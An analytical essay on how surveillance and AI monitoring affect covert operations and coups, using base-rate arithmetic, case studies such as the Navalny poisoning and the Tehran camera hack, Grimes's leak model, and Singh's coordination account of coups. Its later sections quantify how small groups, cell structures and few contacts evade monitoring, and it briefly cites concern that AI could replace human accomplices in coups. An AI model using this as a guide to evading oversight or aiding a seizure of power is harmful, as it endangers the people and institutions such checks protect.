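The system is equally accurate in both examples. An alarm multiplies the odds that somebody is plotting by 990, which is 99 per cent divided by 0.1 per cent. Those odds start at 1 to 99,999 in the general population, and an alarm raises them to about 1 to 100. Among the office-holders they start at 1 to 499 and rise to about 2 to 1. The final row of the table shows the second example with a much less accurate system.

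| Illustrative case | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Plotters as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million people, 1,000 plotters; 99% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 990 | About 100,000 | About 1% |
| 5,000 office-holders, 10 plotters; 99% detection, 0.1% false alarms | About 10 | About 5 | About 66% |
| 5,000 office-holders, 10 plotters; 50% detection, 5% false alarms | 5 | About 250 | About 2% |

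Watching the few people who could do great harm is therefore statistically easier than watching everyone. Part of the advantage is a smaller workload, since a small team can investigate 15 people, or even 255, but not 100,000.

The example assumes that plotters are 200 times as common among the office-holders as in the population. This is reasonable for a coup, because a plot usually needs somebody who commands troops or police. But the list of 5,000 would have to include the right people, and it would miss a plotter who holds no office, such as the minister's cousin. In a year when nobody is plotting, every alarm is false. If the system raises new false alarms at the same rate each month, monitoring the office-holders produces about 60 a year instead of five.

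The example's most important assumption is that a system could achieve such error rates for intentions. Developers of face recognition can train their systems on millions of photographs of people whose names are known. No similar archive of plotters exists, and the known plotters are disproportionately those who failed or won. A general who complains about the president over dinner may be recruiting, just complaining, or still undecided between the two.

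False alarms would probably also be more common among office-holders than in the general population, because secret meetings with armed men are part of their work. But with detection still at 99 per cent, the false-alarm rate among office-holders would have to reach about 20 per cent before an alarm was as weak evidence as it is in the first example. The case for concentrating on a few powerful people is therefore fairly robust, even though the two-thirds figure is sensitive to the false-alarm rate.

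### The threshold dilemma

A monitoring system usually produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score triggers an alarm. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that this forces a trade-off on rulers. A low threshold flags innocent people, who become resentful, and overwhelms the security services with alerts, while a high threshold misses real opponents. In one of their examples, a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It flags nearly all ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people.

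They think better AI can't remove the problem, for three reasons. Dissidents will always be rare. People adapt to what the system is built to detect, by using new slang or leaving their phones at home, so older data becomes a poor guide. And the data comes from officials and vendors who have careers and contracts to protect. Local officials may hide bad news if they are held responsible for stability, or exaggerate the threat if they are under orders to be vigilant.

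Anastasopoulos and Lian's main case is China's pandemic health code, which gave each person a green, yellow or red status that could determine whether they were allowed to travel or leave home. It quarantined some people by mistake, often with no workable way to appeal. In Henan in 2022, officials reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest. After demonstrations spread across the country that November, the government abruptly dropped many restrictions while still pursuing some of the demonstrators. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings "threshold whiplash". The case shows how rigid automated coercion can provoke people, but it is weaker evidence about predicting dissent, because the code was designed around infection and the protesters were angry about the lockdowns.

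Their calculation also assumes a fixed error rate. Better technology can reduce misses and false alarms together, as it has in face recognition. A trade-off would remain, but the ruler might find a smaller one quite tolerable. The disagreement is then about whether algorithms will ever recognise intentions as well as they recognise faces. Anastasopoulos and Lian have the stronger case for now, because people can change the behaviour that an algorithm has learned to recognise, whereas their faces stay the same.

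A detector with a high threshold can be useful even if it misses most of its targets. Lermen and colleagues estimated how their account-matching method would perform if only one in 10,000 of the people it searched for had a match in the database. At a threshold where 90 per cent of its guesses were correct, it would still find about 9 per cent of those who had a match. The estimate is rough, and matching accounts is easier than judging motives. But if a detector of plotters did as well, and each member of a ten-person plot had an independent 9 per cent chance of being detected, the chance of catching at least one would be about 61 per cent, and catching one may be enough to expose the others.

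An alarm can also lead to a second check before anyone is arrested. In the national example, a second check with the same error rates but independent evidence would cut the number of innocent people flagged from about 100,000 to about 100, while still flagging 980 of the plotters. Anastasopoulos and Lian object that human review creates a bottleneck. Language models could relieve it, but a second model reading the same messages will tend to make the same mistakes, such as misreading a joke, so its check may not be independent.

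Some rulers also tolerate mistakes better than the dilemma implies. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that cameras failed to stop the Iranian uprising of January 2026 and that the regime survived through extreme violence. They acknowledge that people censor themselves when they believe they are being watched, but call this a bluff that can collapse when the system visibly fails. Until then, it may work on nervous military officers as well as students.

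Monitoring errors have different consequences when the people being watched are powerful. A student who is wrongly flagged may join a protest, but a general wrongly accused of plotting has troops and now a reason to plot. Failing to detect a general who is plotting is also far more dangerous than failing to detect a student. Adjusting the threshold for flagging people can't fix the problem that those with access to it may be the ones it is supposed to catch.

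### Prediction and reconstruction

Benson suggests asking whether a rival can turn surveillance data into intelligence in real time or can only reconstruct events afterwards. There is much stronger evidence that surveillance data can be used to reconstruct events than to predict them.

When investigators already know of an act or have a suspect, they avoid most of the base-rate problem because they don't have to search the whole population. Anastasopoulos and Lian, who are sceptical about prediction, accept that AI can confirm a person's identity when the state already has a suspect. They consider this a different kind of task from searching millions of citizens for "risky" ones.

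Face recognition shows the same difference on a smaller scale. NIST tests algorithms in an automated mode, where false alarms must be rare, and in an investigative mode, where the algorithm offers its best candidates for a person to examine, as police do after a crime. On the gallery of 12 million mugshots, Neurotechnology reports that its own algorithm missed 0.65 per cent of people in the automated mode and 0.13 per cent when it only had to rank the right person first. The same software misses fewer people in the investigative mode because a person is there to reject the wrong candidates.

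Investigators can also detect more as time passes. A plotter can avoid words he thinks the system flags, but he can't change what he wrote last year if somebody else holds a copy. Investigators can wait for records that take time to appear, such as company filings, and can run next year's better model on this year's data.

Backward searches can still go wrong. If a minister has had contact with 5,000 people over several years, and each has a one in a thousand chance of having a suspicious but innocent connection, the search will turn up about five of them. An investigator who has already decided that the minister is guilty will find them persuasive. A backward search also can't recover a conversation that left no record, and it may come too late.

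Early warning can sometimes come from reconstructing past events instead of predicting future ones. By the time a militia is ready to seize the capital, its sponsor has recruited men, rented land and moved money. To reconstruct these steps before the attack, an investigator would need a lead, such as an unpaid guard or an odd invoice, and enough time to follow it.

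## How covert operations have fared under heavy surveillance

Governments worried about exposure long before AI, because a witness with a telephone could call a newspaper. Joseph and Poznansky (2018), in *Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure*, examined whether this worry affected what American leaders did during the Cold War. They compared data on communications networks in potential target countries with declassified cases in which the United States tried to subvert a foreign government, either militarily or by interfering in an election.

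American leaders were less likely to choose covert action over either open intervention or inaction when the potential target had dense networks. The result held for five measures of a country's networks and passed placebo tests, which check that an effect doesn't appear where the theory predicts none.

*Covert Sources of Digital Economic Backwardness* (Watson 2024), an undergraduate thesis that Joseph supervised, describes the data in more detail. The network data cover radio, television, telephones and newspapers in each country over time, and the interventions come from two lists that other scholars compiled. According to a Wilson Center paper on Cold War disinformation, one list contains 63 American attempts at regime change by covert means alone, of which 24 succeeded. Access to communications technology rose everywhere during the period, but it was consistently low in the countries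 that the United States targeted covertly.

The study is about decisions, so it doesn't measure how often operations in well-connected countries were exposed. It suggests that fear of exposure stopped some operations before they began. *Crisis of Secrecy* (de Buchet, 2025) reports Poznansky's later finding that decision-makers were well aware of the risk and became more cautious because of it.

There are three reasons to be cautious about generalising from the Cold War result. First, countries with many telephones also tended to be richer and better governed, which gave Washington other reasons to leave them alone. Statistical controls can remove such differences only if they have been measured. Second, the data cover only one government, which faced a free press and an elected legislature. A ruler with neither may care less about embarrassment. Third, the operations were attempts to bring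 down or replace governments, which usually take far more people and money than a single killing or bribe.

Joseph and Poznansky suggest that Cold War-style covert operations may be over. They may be right about secret armies, but communications networks also give covert actors new ways to reach people. Watson points out that the more people use social media, the more of them a foreign government can secretly influence, as Russia's Internet Research Agency did in 2016. Warner expects many more countries to take up covert action in cyberspace unless the victims find ways to stop it. Better communications have therefore probably changed which covert operations governments choose and how many they run.

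Good networks in a target state may also lead a powerful state to use open force. Watson shows how with a simple model in which a strong state wants to overthrow a weaker one and compares each method's chance of success minus its cost. In one version, covert action costs 0.1 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time against a target with poor networks, but only 20 per cent of the time against a target with good ones. It is therefore worth 0.3 to the attacker in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Open force costs 0.5. If we suppose that it succeeds 70 per cent of the time whatever the networks are like, it is worth 0.2, so the attacker does better with covert action against poor networks and with open force against good ones.

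The attacker prefers covert action when the target's networks are poor, because it is worth 0.3, but invades when they are good, because covert action is then worth only 0.1. Better detection of plots therefore cuts the target's chance of survival from 60 to 30 per cent. In this example, the target does better to keep its networks poor unless good ones would at least double the value of staying in power.

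The numbers are illustrative, and Watson offers the model as a theory of why some threatened governments restrict the internet. But the logic also applies to domestic covert action. An interior minister who can no longer hide a militia might give up, or he might send in the police openly.

### What the services report

The US Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) examines how well the FBI protects its operations from ubiquitous technical surveillance. It reports that the FBI has dealt with compromises through every kind of trace used in such surveillance. Some FBI and CIA officials call the threat "existential".

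Some of the FBI's opponents in these cases were criminal groups rather than states. The head of an organised crime family suspected an employee of informing and searched the employee's call log for numbers that might belong to law enforcement. The drug cartel whose hacker followed an FBI official through Mexico City used what it learned to intimidate and, in some instances, kill potential witnesses.

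In December 2022 the auditors also called the FBI's response to the threat disjointed and inconsistent, so some of the exposure may be avoidable. The FBI's director then classed the threat as a top-level risk, and the bureau set up a group of senior executives to identify its weaknesses. The auditors thought the group's findings were too general, and saw no evidence that it had considered many of the specific weaknesses the counter-intelligence division had already found. The FBI did introduce a mandatory 45-minute training course, which all staff repeat every two years.

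American police forces have similar worries. Biometric Update's *Law enforcement warned of 'existential' threat from ubiquitous technical surveillance* describes a report by the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, which includes a case where activists used AI to reconstruct the faces of masked immigration officers. They then identified the officers with image searches and posted their personal details online. (An AI reconstruction is partly a guess, so this method could easily name the wrong person.)

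In 2018, a senior CIA technology officer said that local security services in many places abroad knew where the agency's people were without having to follow them. *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, by Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, quotes the officer and adds that biometric passports make it much harder to travel under a false name, and that a false identity looks suspicious without a social media history going back years.

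Staff records can also expose an officer. Criminal Legal News describes how a rival service can search embassy staff lists for odd career histories, extra pay for hazardous work, or salaries that don't match a person's title. Much of this information is public, and a large theft of US government personnel files in 2014 probably filled many of the gaps.

Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher who served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, gives the most detailed account of how AI changes surveillance. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal that expresses his personal views, he explains that following a trained officer used to require several teams, with vehicles and a lot of waiting, so only the most capable services could do it regularly. Cameras have reduced the work, and AI can now search the recordings for the few moments that matter, such as an officer brushing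 past a stranger in the street. Face recognition can then identify the stranger.

Mulligan thinks even this has limits. Many people in every city drop paper cups, and very occasionally one of them is a spy leaving a message. A surveillance system could not investigate every cup, but it could investigate every cup dropped by someone already suspected of being a spy. This is the base-rate problem again, and the solution is again to watch a short list of people closely. An officer whom nobody suspects is therefore much safer than one on the list, and Mulligan expects protecting officers' cover to matter more than ever.

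Harding concludes that traditional intelligence collection has become nearly impossible without extraordinary precautions, while Mulligan expects human spies to become more valuable. These views are compatible if spying becomes rarer and more expensive. Neither Harding nor Mulligan gives a failure rate, and the public version of the FBI audit blacks out most details of the compromises. The agencies have some reason to emphasise the threat because it helps them ask for money, but the auditors who criticised the FBI had no such motive.

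Most of this testimony concerns espionage, where an officer may need to meet the same source for years without anyone noticing. Mulligan explicitly sets covert action aside, saying only that AI will affect it profoundly. A covert action may need only one unnoticed visit, so it could succeed under surveillance that would ruin a spy network.

### Operations that investigators reconstructed

In January 2010, a team killed a senior member of Hamas, the Palestinian militant group, in Dubai. Dubai authorities used surveillance cameras, travel records and phone records to identify the suspected killers within a month, and attributed the operation to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Investigators could start with the victim's last hours, identify the people who had been near him, and then trace the flights and phones those people had used, all without a record of the killing itself.

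Harding thinks AI would make such an investigation much easier now. A service with access to enough cameras could start with one picture of a suspected officer and search for everywhere he had been over the previous ten years and everyone he had been seen with. This could expose unrelated operations.

The poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020 shows that investigators outside government can expose a covert operation. Bellingcat, an independent group that investigates with public and leaked data, compared leaked phone records and flight records with Navalny's memory of his travels to look for people who seemed to be following him. It found officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. One of them had turned on his phone on the night of the poisoning, and it connected to a mast just north of Navalny's hotel. By November, Bellingcat's researcher Christo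 Grozev could tell Navalny that he had probably found the men who tried to kill him.

A team that follows someone from city to city leaves travel records that match the victim's, and few other people would match several trips by chance. Suppose that ten million people fly within a country, and that one in a thousand of them visits any given city around the same dates as the victim. About 10,000 people would match the first trip by chance, but only about ten would match two trips, and the expected number matching three is 0.01. This calculation assumes that people travel independently. In practice, colleagues travel together and salespeople have regular routes, so an investigator would still need to check the names.

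Bellingcat also identified the Russian officers who poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England, in 2018. De Buchet points out that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, issued its officers consecutively numbered passports, a bureaucratic weakness that helps this kind of investigation. Each passport might pass inspection alone, but investigators who know one number can look for the neighbouring ones.

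These investigators used records that the officers could not avoid creating when they travelled and communicated. An officer who leaves his phone off can avoid one kind of trace, but he still has to cross a border or stay somewhere. The cases also show that a small mistake can matter even when a well-prepared service has otherwise been careful.

De Buchet also cites a case from 2014, when material on social media proved that Russia had secretly sent troops into a conflict. She argues that anyone with a mobile phone can now expose foreign interference, and that thousands of pieces of evidence together can provoke an international response. The people who record such evidence may not know that they have exposed anything.

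In each of these operations, the attackers still reached their target. The man in Dubai died, and Navalny and the Skripals were poisoned. Investigators identified the suspects well enough to embarrass the sponsors, but too late to protect the victims. (Whether the sponsors suffered for it is a separate matter.)

### Operations that achieved surprise

In September 2024, more than 3,000 pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group and political party, exploded at the same time. Harding says that this Israeli operation disabled most of Hezbollah's fighting force and cut its communications. Israeli air strikes then killed much of its leadership. She says Israel planned these attacks in detail over several years, using nearly two decades of intelligence about Hezbollah's leaders and positions.

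The pager plan stayed secret even though the victims carried the evidence in their pockets. Suppose each of 3,000 devices had an independent one in a thousand chance of giving the plan away, perhaps because it malfunctioned and a curious owner opened it. There would be about a 95 per cent chance that at least one did. For the plan to have an even chance of staying secret, the risk from each pager had to be below about one in 4,300. The plan put thousands of pieces of physical evidence into circulation, so its secrecy depended on each one looking completely ordinary.

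Israel reportedly hid its operation in Tehran in a different way. On 28 February 2026, at the start of a joint attack with the United States, Israeli jets killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, by dropping about 30 bombs on his compound. Kharade (2026), in *Israel Used Hacked Traffic Cameras, Mobile Networks To Track Khamenei*, summarises a Financial Times report that Israeli intelligence had gained access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier, and that it encrypted the recordings and sent them to servers in Israel.

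One Tehran traffic camera showed where Khamenei's bodyguards parked their cars. Analysts combined such footage with other intelligence to work out the guards' addresses, shifts and routes to work, and which officials they protected. They could then infer the movements of those officials, who were much harder to observe directly. Israel also searched billions of data points for connections showing who made decisions in the Iranian government. JNS's *Israel 'hacked' Tehran's traffic cameras to pinpoint Khamenei's location* adds that AI systems processed the data, and that Israel brought the attack forward after the CIA learned when Khamenei would be meeting other leaders.

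On the morning of the strike, Israel reportedly disrupted about ten to twelve mobile phone masts near the compound so that anyone calling to warn the guards would hear a busy signal. The attackers needed to block calls for only a few minutes.

The report relies mainly on unnamed Israeli officials, who had reasons to advertise their service's abilities. They may also have preferred to credit cameras to protect human sources. Kharade says Mossad had recruited agents, and that a separate American human source helped confirm that Khamenei was there. It is therefore hard to say how much the cameras contributed, or whether the attack would have failed without them.

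If the account is broadly right, though, it is evidence against the idea that long-running secrets are bound to fail. The hacking lasted for years in a capital with a powerful security service. Hacking the cameras didn't require keeping anyone in Tehran on a payroll, and the cameras kept working normally for their owners. A successful intrusion into a computer network may leave much less evidence than a secret militia, which leaves more every month.

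Iran has also used private security cameras in Israel to gather intelligence in real time, according to an earlier Bloomberg report cited in Nairametrics' *Israel hacked Iran's traffic cameras to trace Khamenei* (2026). NEWSru.co.il's *Выявлен взлом сотен камер наблюдения возле стратегических объектов* (2026) reported that hackers had broken into more than 250 cameras in Israel, including some near strategic sites, between April 2025 and April 2026.

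After the war in Iran showed how AI could help to target enemies, Russia shut down a system that protected President Vladimir Putin, according to The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026). A leader who fills his capital with cameras to watch his opponents also records his own guards, and somebody else might steal the recordings.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

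An attack can surprise its target even when the target has evidence that it is coming. Before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence had collected a great deal of evidence about its plans. At least a year earlier, it had obtained a copy of the attack plan, which explained how Hamas would disable the cameras and sensors on the border fence. Months before the attack, an analyst reported that a Hamas training exercise matched the plan. A separate unit whose job was to challenge official assumptions issued four warnings that Hamas was preparing for a confrontation, and Egypt warned that something big was coming. The night before the attack, the security services saw dozens of Israeli SIM cards become active.

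Hamas still sent hundreds of fighters across the border, and about 1,200 people died. Harding blames the failure on officials interpreting new evidence to fit what they already believed about Hamas. This may be right, but the warnings are much easier to recognise now that we know what happened. When officials receive warnings about an armed neighbour every month, most will not be followed by an attack. These officials face the same threshold dilemma as an automated system. Better intelligence collection may give them more warnings without making it clearer which to believe.

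By contrast, the United States believed the warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Commercial satellite images, other commercial data and social media had revealed the Russian deployments well before the attack, and the US government also published some of its own intelligence. Harding says that this helped discredit Russia's false stories and persuade allies to support Ukraine, but didn't stop the invasion. An army of that size is very hard to hide, and a government willing to act openly can proceed even after its plans are exposed.

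The two cases show that having evidence of a planned attack, acting on it in time, and preventing the attack are separate things, though discussions of surveillance often combine them. Israel had the evidence but didn't act on it in time, while the United States acted on its evidence but couldn't change Russia's decision. Better surveillance would not obviously have prevented either attack.

### Why surprise outlasts anonymity

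In the operations above, the attack usually came as a surprise, but the attackers were often identified afterwards. One reason is that stored records are much better for reconstructing a known event than for predicting a future one.

Planners can also choose when to act. If they think someone has discovered the plan, they can delay, change or abandon it. Once they have carried it out, they can no longer stop an investigation by cancelling.

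Some sponsors don't try to stay anonymous for long. Israel and the United States attacked Iran openly, so they needed to hide their preparations only until the bombs fell. This makes the Tehran operation clandestine rather than covert. The Russian state, by contrast, had an interest in denying its role in the Navalny operation indefinitely.

AI might weaken the pattern if it made investigations fast enough. Harding imagines a case five years from now in which an intended victim detects poison in his tea and posts a photograph online. An investigator uses an AI assistant to trace the assassin through passport records and cameras, then calls the local police before the assassin can leave the city. The search still starts only when the victim notices the poison, so faster investigations would make it much harder to escape after an attempt but would not necessarily help anyone predict one.

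Detecting a coup late would be worse than detecting a poisoning late, because the coup's leaders might control the police before an investigation finished. But they would also have to tell many more people in advance, which would give anyone watching more chances to find out early.

### Operations missing from the record

Known cases are not a fair sample of covert operations. Undiscovered operations can't appear in a list of exposures, and operations that a security service quietly stopped may not appear either. Omitting the first kind makes covert operations look easier to detect than they are, while omitting the second makes them look harder to stop.

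| What happens | Number | Does the public learn that there was an operation? |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor abandons it for fear of exposure | 30 | No |
| A watcher discovers it and quietly stops it | 20 | No |
| The sponsor carries it out, and nobody recognises it | 15 | No |
| The sponsor carries it out and stays unidentified | 7 | Yes |
| The sponsor carries it out, and investigators identify it | 28 | Yes |

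In this example, the public would know about 35 operations, all of which achieved surprise. Investigators identified the sponsor in 80 per cent of them. But sponsors attempted 70 operations, of which only 50 (71 per cent) achieved surprise, and investigators identified the sponsor in only 56 per cent of those 50. The public record would therefore make surprise look easier to achieve, and anonymity harder to keep, than they really are.

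Some foiled plots become public because arrests lead to trials or officials boast of their success. But a security service often has reasons to keep quiet, such as protecting an informant or feeding false information to the plotters. Harding suspects that secret intelligence prevents a handful of crises for every public exposure by Bellingcat. This is a guess, but it supports the idea that plots that fail before an attack are under-represented.

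Undiscovered successes are even harder to estimate. A violent act leaves a body or a damaged building that somebody has to explain. A payment to an official may look like an ordinary business transaction, and a planted news story may look like any other. Even a killing can escape the record if doctors attribute the death to natural causes. The known cases therefore probably overstate the risk of exposure much more for quiet operations than for explosions.

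The cases also come from places where evidence was unusually accessible. Dubai had plenty of cameras and a government willing to use them against the killers. Bellingcat had access to leaked Russian phone data and to a surviving victim who could remember where he had been. We would know less about a similar operation in a country where records rarely leak, and perhaps nothing if the authorities never opened an investigation. Careless operations are probably over-represented too, because careful teams are less likely to get caught.

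Historians can correct some of this bias when governments open their archives. The declassified records behind Joseph and Poznansky's study cover operations regardless of outcome, so they are a better guide to how often leaders tried covert action than a list of newspaper exposures. But declassification takes decades, and governments choose what to release. Comparable records of operations under AI monitoring will not be available for a long time.

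Large leaks provide a different sample. When Edward Snowden took an estimated million pages from the US National Security Agency in 2013, he exposed carefully run programmes as well as any careless ones, because what he released depended on his access to the files rather than on a mistake in each operation. Such leaks are rare, though, and cover only the agencies where they happen.

The evidence is probably weakest for covert action at home. The Emirati police and Bellingcat could investigate foreign services and Russian officers because the suspects' superiors couldn't order them to stop. But a minister who uses a secret militia against his own country's opposition may have authority over the police who would investigate it and the cameras they would search, so failed operations abroad are much weaker evidence of how his would fare.

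## How many people must know

A minister who controls the police still depends on the people who carry out his plan. Any of them might boast, change sides, lose a phone or come under suspicion for something else. He also has to approach each recruit, and anyone who refuses may know enough to report him. Keeping the group small reduces all these risks and also helps him evade AI monitoring.

### A model of leaks

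David Grimes, then a researcher at Oxford, tried to calculate how the risk grows with numbers. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), he wanted to show that a faked moon landing, for example, would have needed too many people to stay secret for long. His model assumes that a fixed group of N people knows the secret, and that each has the same small chance p of giving it away in any year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that all of them keep quiet for a year is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one doesn't is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Grimes uses this as the expected number of fatal leaks per year. The chance of exposure within t years is then:

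1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ))

When the risk is small, it is approximately t × N × p, so doubling either the group size or the time roughly doubles it.

The table gives the chance of exposure within two years for a group of fifty and a group of five. The first two values of p are the lowest and highest that Grimes estimated from real scandals. The other two are assumptions, chosen to show what happens if people are less discreet or watchers are better.

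| Yearly chance that one person gives the secret away | 50 people know | 5 people know |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 in a million (Grimes's lowest estimate) | 0.04% | 0.004% |
| About 2 in 10,000 (Grimes's highest estimate) | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 (assumed) | 9% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 (assumed) | 55% | 9% |

Suppose that p is 1 in 1,000, and that better monitoring then makes each person ten times as likely to expose the plot. A group of fifty would go from a 9 per cent risk to 55 per cent. But a minister who could manage with five people would be back at 9 per cent, as if the monitoring had never improved. (Grimes's p covers only leaks from inside the group. Here it also has to cover the chance that a watcher catches one of its members.)

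Shrinking the group may help even more against software that looks for suspicious contacts between people. Fifty people can form 1,225 pairs, while five can form ten. If each pair that meets is equally likely to attract attention, a group one tenth the size could be over a hundred times harder to notice. This assumes that everyone in the group meets everyone else, which fifty plotters would not do.

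The formula gives odd results for very large groups because it uses a probability as a rate, which limits the expected number of leaks to one a year. Even if everyone alive knew the secret, the calculated chance of exposure would take three years to reach 95 per cent. The limit makes little difference for groups of fifty or fewer, unless p is high.

### Estimating the chance of a leak

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals that insiders exposed. One was PRISM, the National Security Agency programme that Edward Snowden revealed. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left black men with syphilis untreated for decades, although penicillin would have cured them. The third was the FBI's misleading forensic evidence. In each case he assumed that the chance of exposure was at least a half by the time the scandal broke, and solved the equation for p.

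Grimes used three cases to estimate p, the chance that any one person exposes the secret in a given year. PRISM, with 30,000 people over six years, gives about 4 in a million. Tuskegee, with 6,700 people over 25 years, gives almost the same figure, while the FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gives a figure 60 times higher. Grimes used the lowest estimate for his main results to give the imagined conspirators every advantage. Even so, he found that at most about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5 per cent risk of exposure. If p were 1 in 1,000, the limit would be ten people.

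The philosopher Kurtis Hagen criticises Grimes's estimate at length in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). All three conspiracies it is based on came to light, so they are as unrepresentative as other known cases, and a value of p drawn from them may be too high. Grimes accepts that this might bias his figure, but thinks his cautious assumptions more than offset the bias. He adds that even fairly small conspiracies such as Watergate have come out quickly, though Watergate is also a case that was exposed.

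The headcounts bias the estimate in the other direction. The figure of 30,000 is the entire staff of the NSA, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, thinks the number who knew could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. With 300 people, the same calculation gives a p of about 4 in 10,000, and with about 120 it gives 1 in 1,000. The table's assumed value is therefore not outlandish, but the data can't confirm it. Robbins also points out that none of the three cases was a small conspiracy of ten or twenty people, the size that matters most for a plot at the top of a government.

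Robbins also found a mathematical mistake in the versions of the model where conspirators die off. In those versions, the chance that a secret has already come out falls as the years pass, which is impossible. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, restated the model so that the risk adds up over time. The formula for a fixed group stayed the same.

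Who should count towards N is also disputed. Hagen reports an objection by another philosopher, M Dentith, that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, exposed fraud at the FBI laboratory but had taken no part in it. Hagen replies that all three worked for the institutions concerned, which put them in a position to find out. For the minister, this means that a ministry accountant who has never heard of the militia may be as dangerous as a member of it. The minister also has much less choice about his accomplices' colleagues than about the accomplices themselves.

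The value of p also differs from person to person. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* quotes the philosopher Charles Pigden, who argues that people are more likely to defect when they have little to lose and much to gain. A powerful actor can change both by promoting people who stay loyal and punishing people who don't. If he picks only the five most trustworthy of his fifty candidates, he lowers p as well as N. Punishment doesn't deter everyone, though, since Snowden leaked even though he could expect severe punishment.

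The model also leaves out the risk of recruitment, because it begins after everyone has joined. Suppose each person the minister approaches has a 2 per cent chance of reporting him. If he approaches fifty people, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one will report him, compared with 10 per cent if he approaches five. Acting quickly doesn't reduce this risk. If p is 1 in 1,000, a plot involving fifty people has only about a 0.4 per cent chance of leaking in a month, so most of the danger in a short plot may come from recruitment.

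### Secrecy and efficiency

The minister would keep his secret best by telling nobody, but he needs people to do things, and they need to talk to one another. Criminologists call this the trade-off between security and efficiency. *Criminal network security* (Duxbury and Haynie, 2019) describes organised criminal groups as constantly balancing the two. Members need frequent contact to coordinate, but that contact makes it harder to stay hidden from the police. According to *Zero-inflated stochastic block modeling of efficiency-security tradeoffs in weighted criminal networks* (2024), such groups also keep several members with similar contacts, so that the network survives if it loses one of them.

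*How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) gives a mathematical model of the trade-off criminals face in sharing information. Criminals can't go to court when a partner cheats them, so they have to sustain cooperation themselves. Sharing information widely can help them do that, but it also leaves the organisation more vulnerable to the police. The model can account for two familiar structures, hierarchies and separate cells.

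Dividing the minister's militia into cells would protect it but make it harder to coordinate. If all fifty men know one another, an investigator who persuades one of them to cooperate can find the other 49. Suppose the commander divides them into ten cells of five and deals only with the ten cell leaders. An ordinary member can then name four people, and a leader can name only those four and the commander. The number of links that monitoring software could discover falls from 1,225 to 110. But a cell in trouble can't ask another for help, and one that hears nothing for a week can't tell whether the plan has changed or the police have arrested somebody. These are serious problems in a coup, because every unit has to move at the same hour.

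Real networks change shape under pressure. Morselli and Petit (2007), in *Law enforcement disruption of a drug importation network*, followed communications within a drug ring as the police targeted it intensively. The ring became less centralised, and the people at its centre changed. Morselli and Petit suggest that under intensive control such flexibility, which researchers usually regard as a strength, may contribute to a network's downfall. One possible reason is that reorganising requires new contacts, which the police can observe. Manzi and Calderoni (2026), in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, found that how well simulated trafficking groups withstood arrests depended on the groups' strategies and on the intensity and timing of the arrests. There may therefore be no single best structure for a group to adopt.

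The comparison with drug rings is limited because traffickers have to keep trading, whereas a coup happens once. The minister also has a legal chain of command, which traffickers lack. He can order a barracks to prepare for an exercise, and hundreds of soldiers will get ready without knowing why. Dentith similarly argues against Grimes that people can take part in a conspiracy without realising it. The number who must know can therefore be far smaller than the number who must act, at least until the action begins.

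### Coups as coordination

Once a coup begins, its leaders have to tell everyone about it. This follows from Naunihal Singh's account of coups in *Seizing Power* (2014), which is summarised in Good Authority's review, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, thinks coups are coordination games, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and so acts on beliefs about what they will do. Many people instead expect the stronger or more popular side to win.

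Singh compiled a database of all known coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, and studied seven in Ghana and one in the Soviet Union in detail. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They chose the side that seemed more likely to win, partly out of self-interest and partly to protect their soldiers.

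For example, ten battalion commanders might all prefer the existing government but each join whichever side they expect most of the others to join. On an ordinary day they all expect the others to obey the government, so they obey it too. If a general convinces each of them that the others have joined him, they will all follow him, although none of them wanted a coup.

Private messages to ten commanders might not be enough to start a coup, because each would know what the general had told him but not what the others had heard or whether they believed it. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh says plotters need a public broadcast because everybody then knows that everybody else has heard the same thing. This is why they so often seize radio and television stations. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher Tom Davidson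 describes another tactic, in which plotters call the senior officers together, announce that everyone there has agreed to the coup, and wait for someone to object. If nobody does, each officer has reason to think the others support it.

The secret group can therefore be small. Davidson gives the example of a leader who wins with a tenth of the armed forces because the rest, who would have preferred the old government, never find out that they agree with one another. He worries that AI could replace many of the people plotters now have to win over. Singh also found that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers. Generals may need fewer accomplices too, because they can give orders where a captain would have to recruit.

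Plotters still have to weigh secrecy against preparation, because each commander they recruit beforehand makes their announcement more convincing but might also report them. The government's supporters also hear the announcement and can make one of their own.

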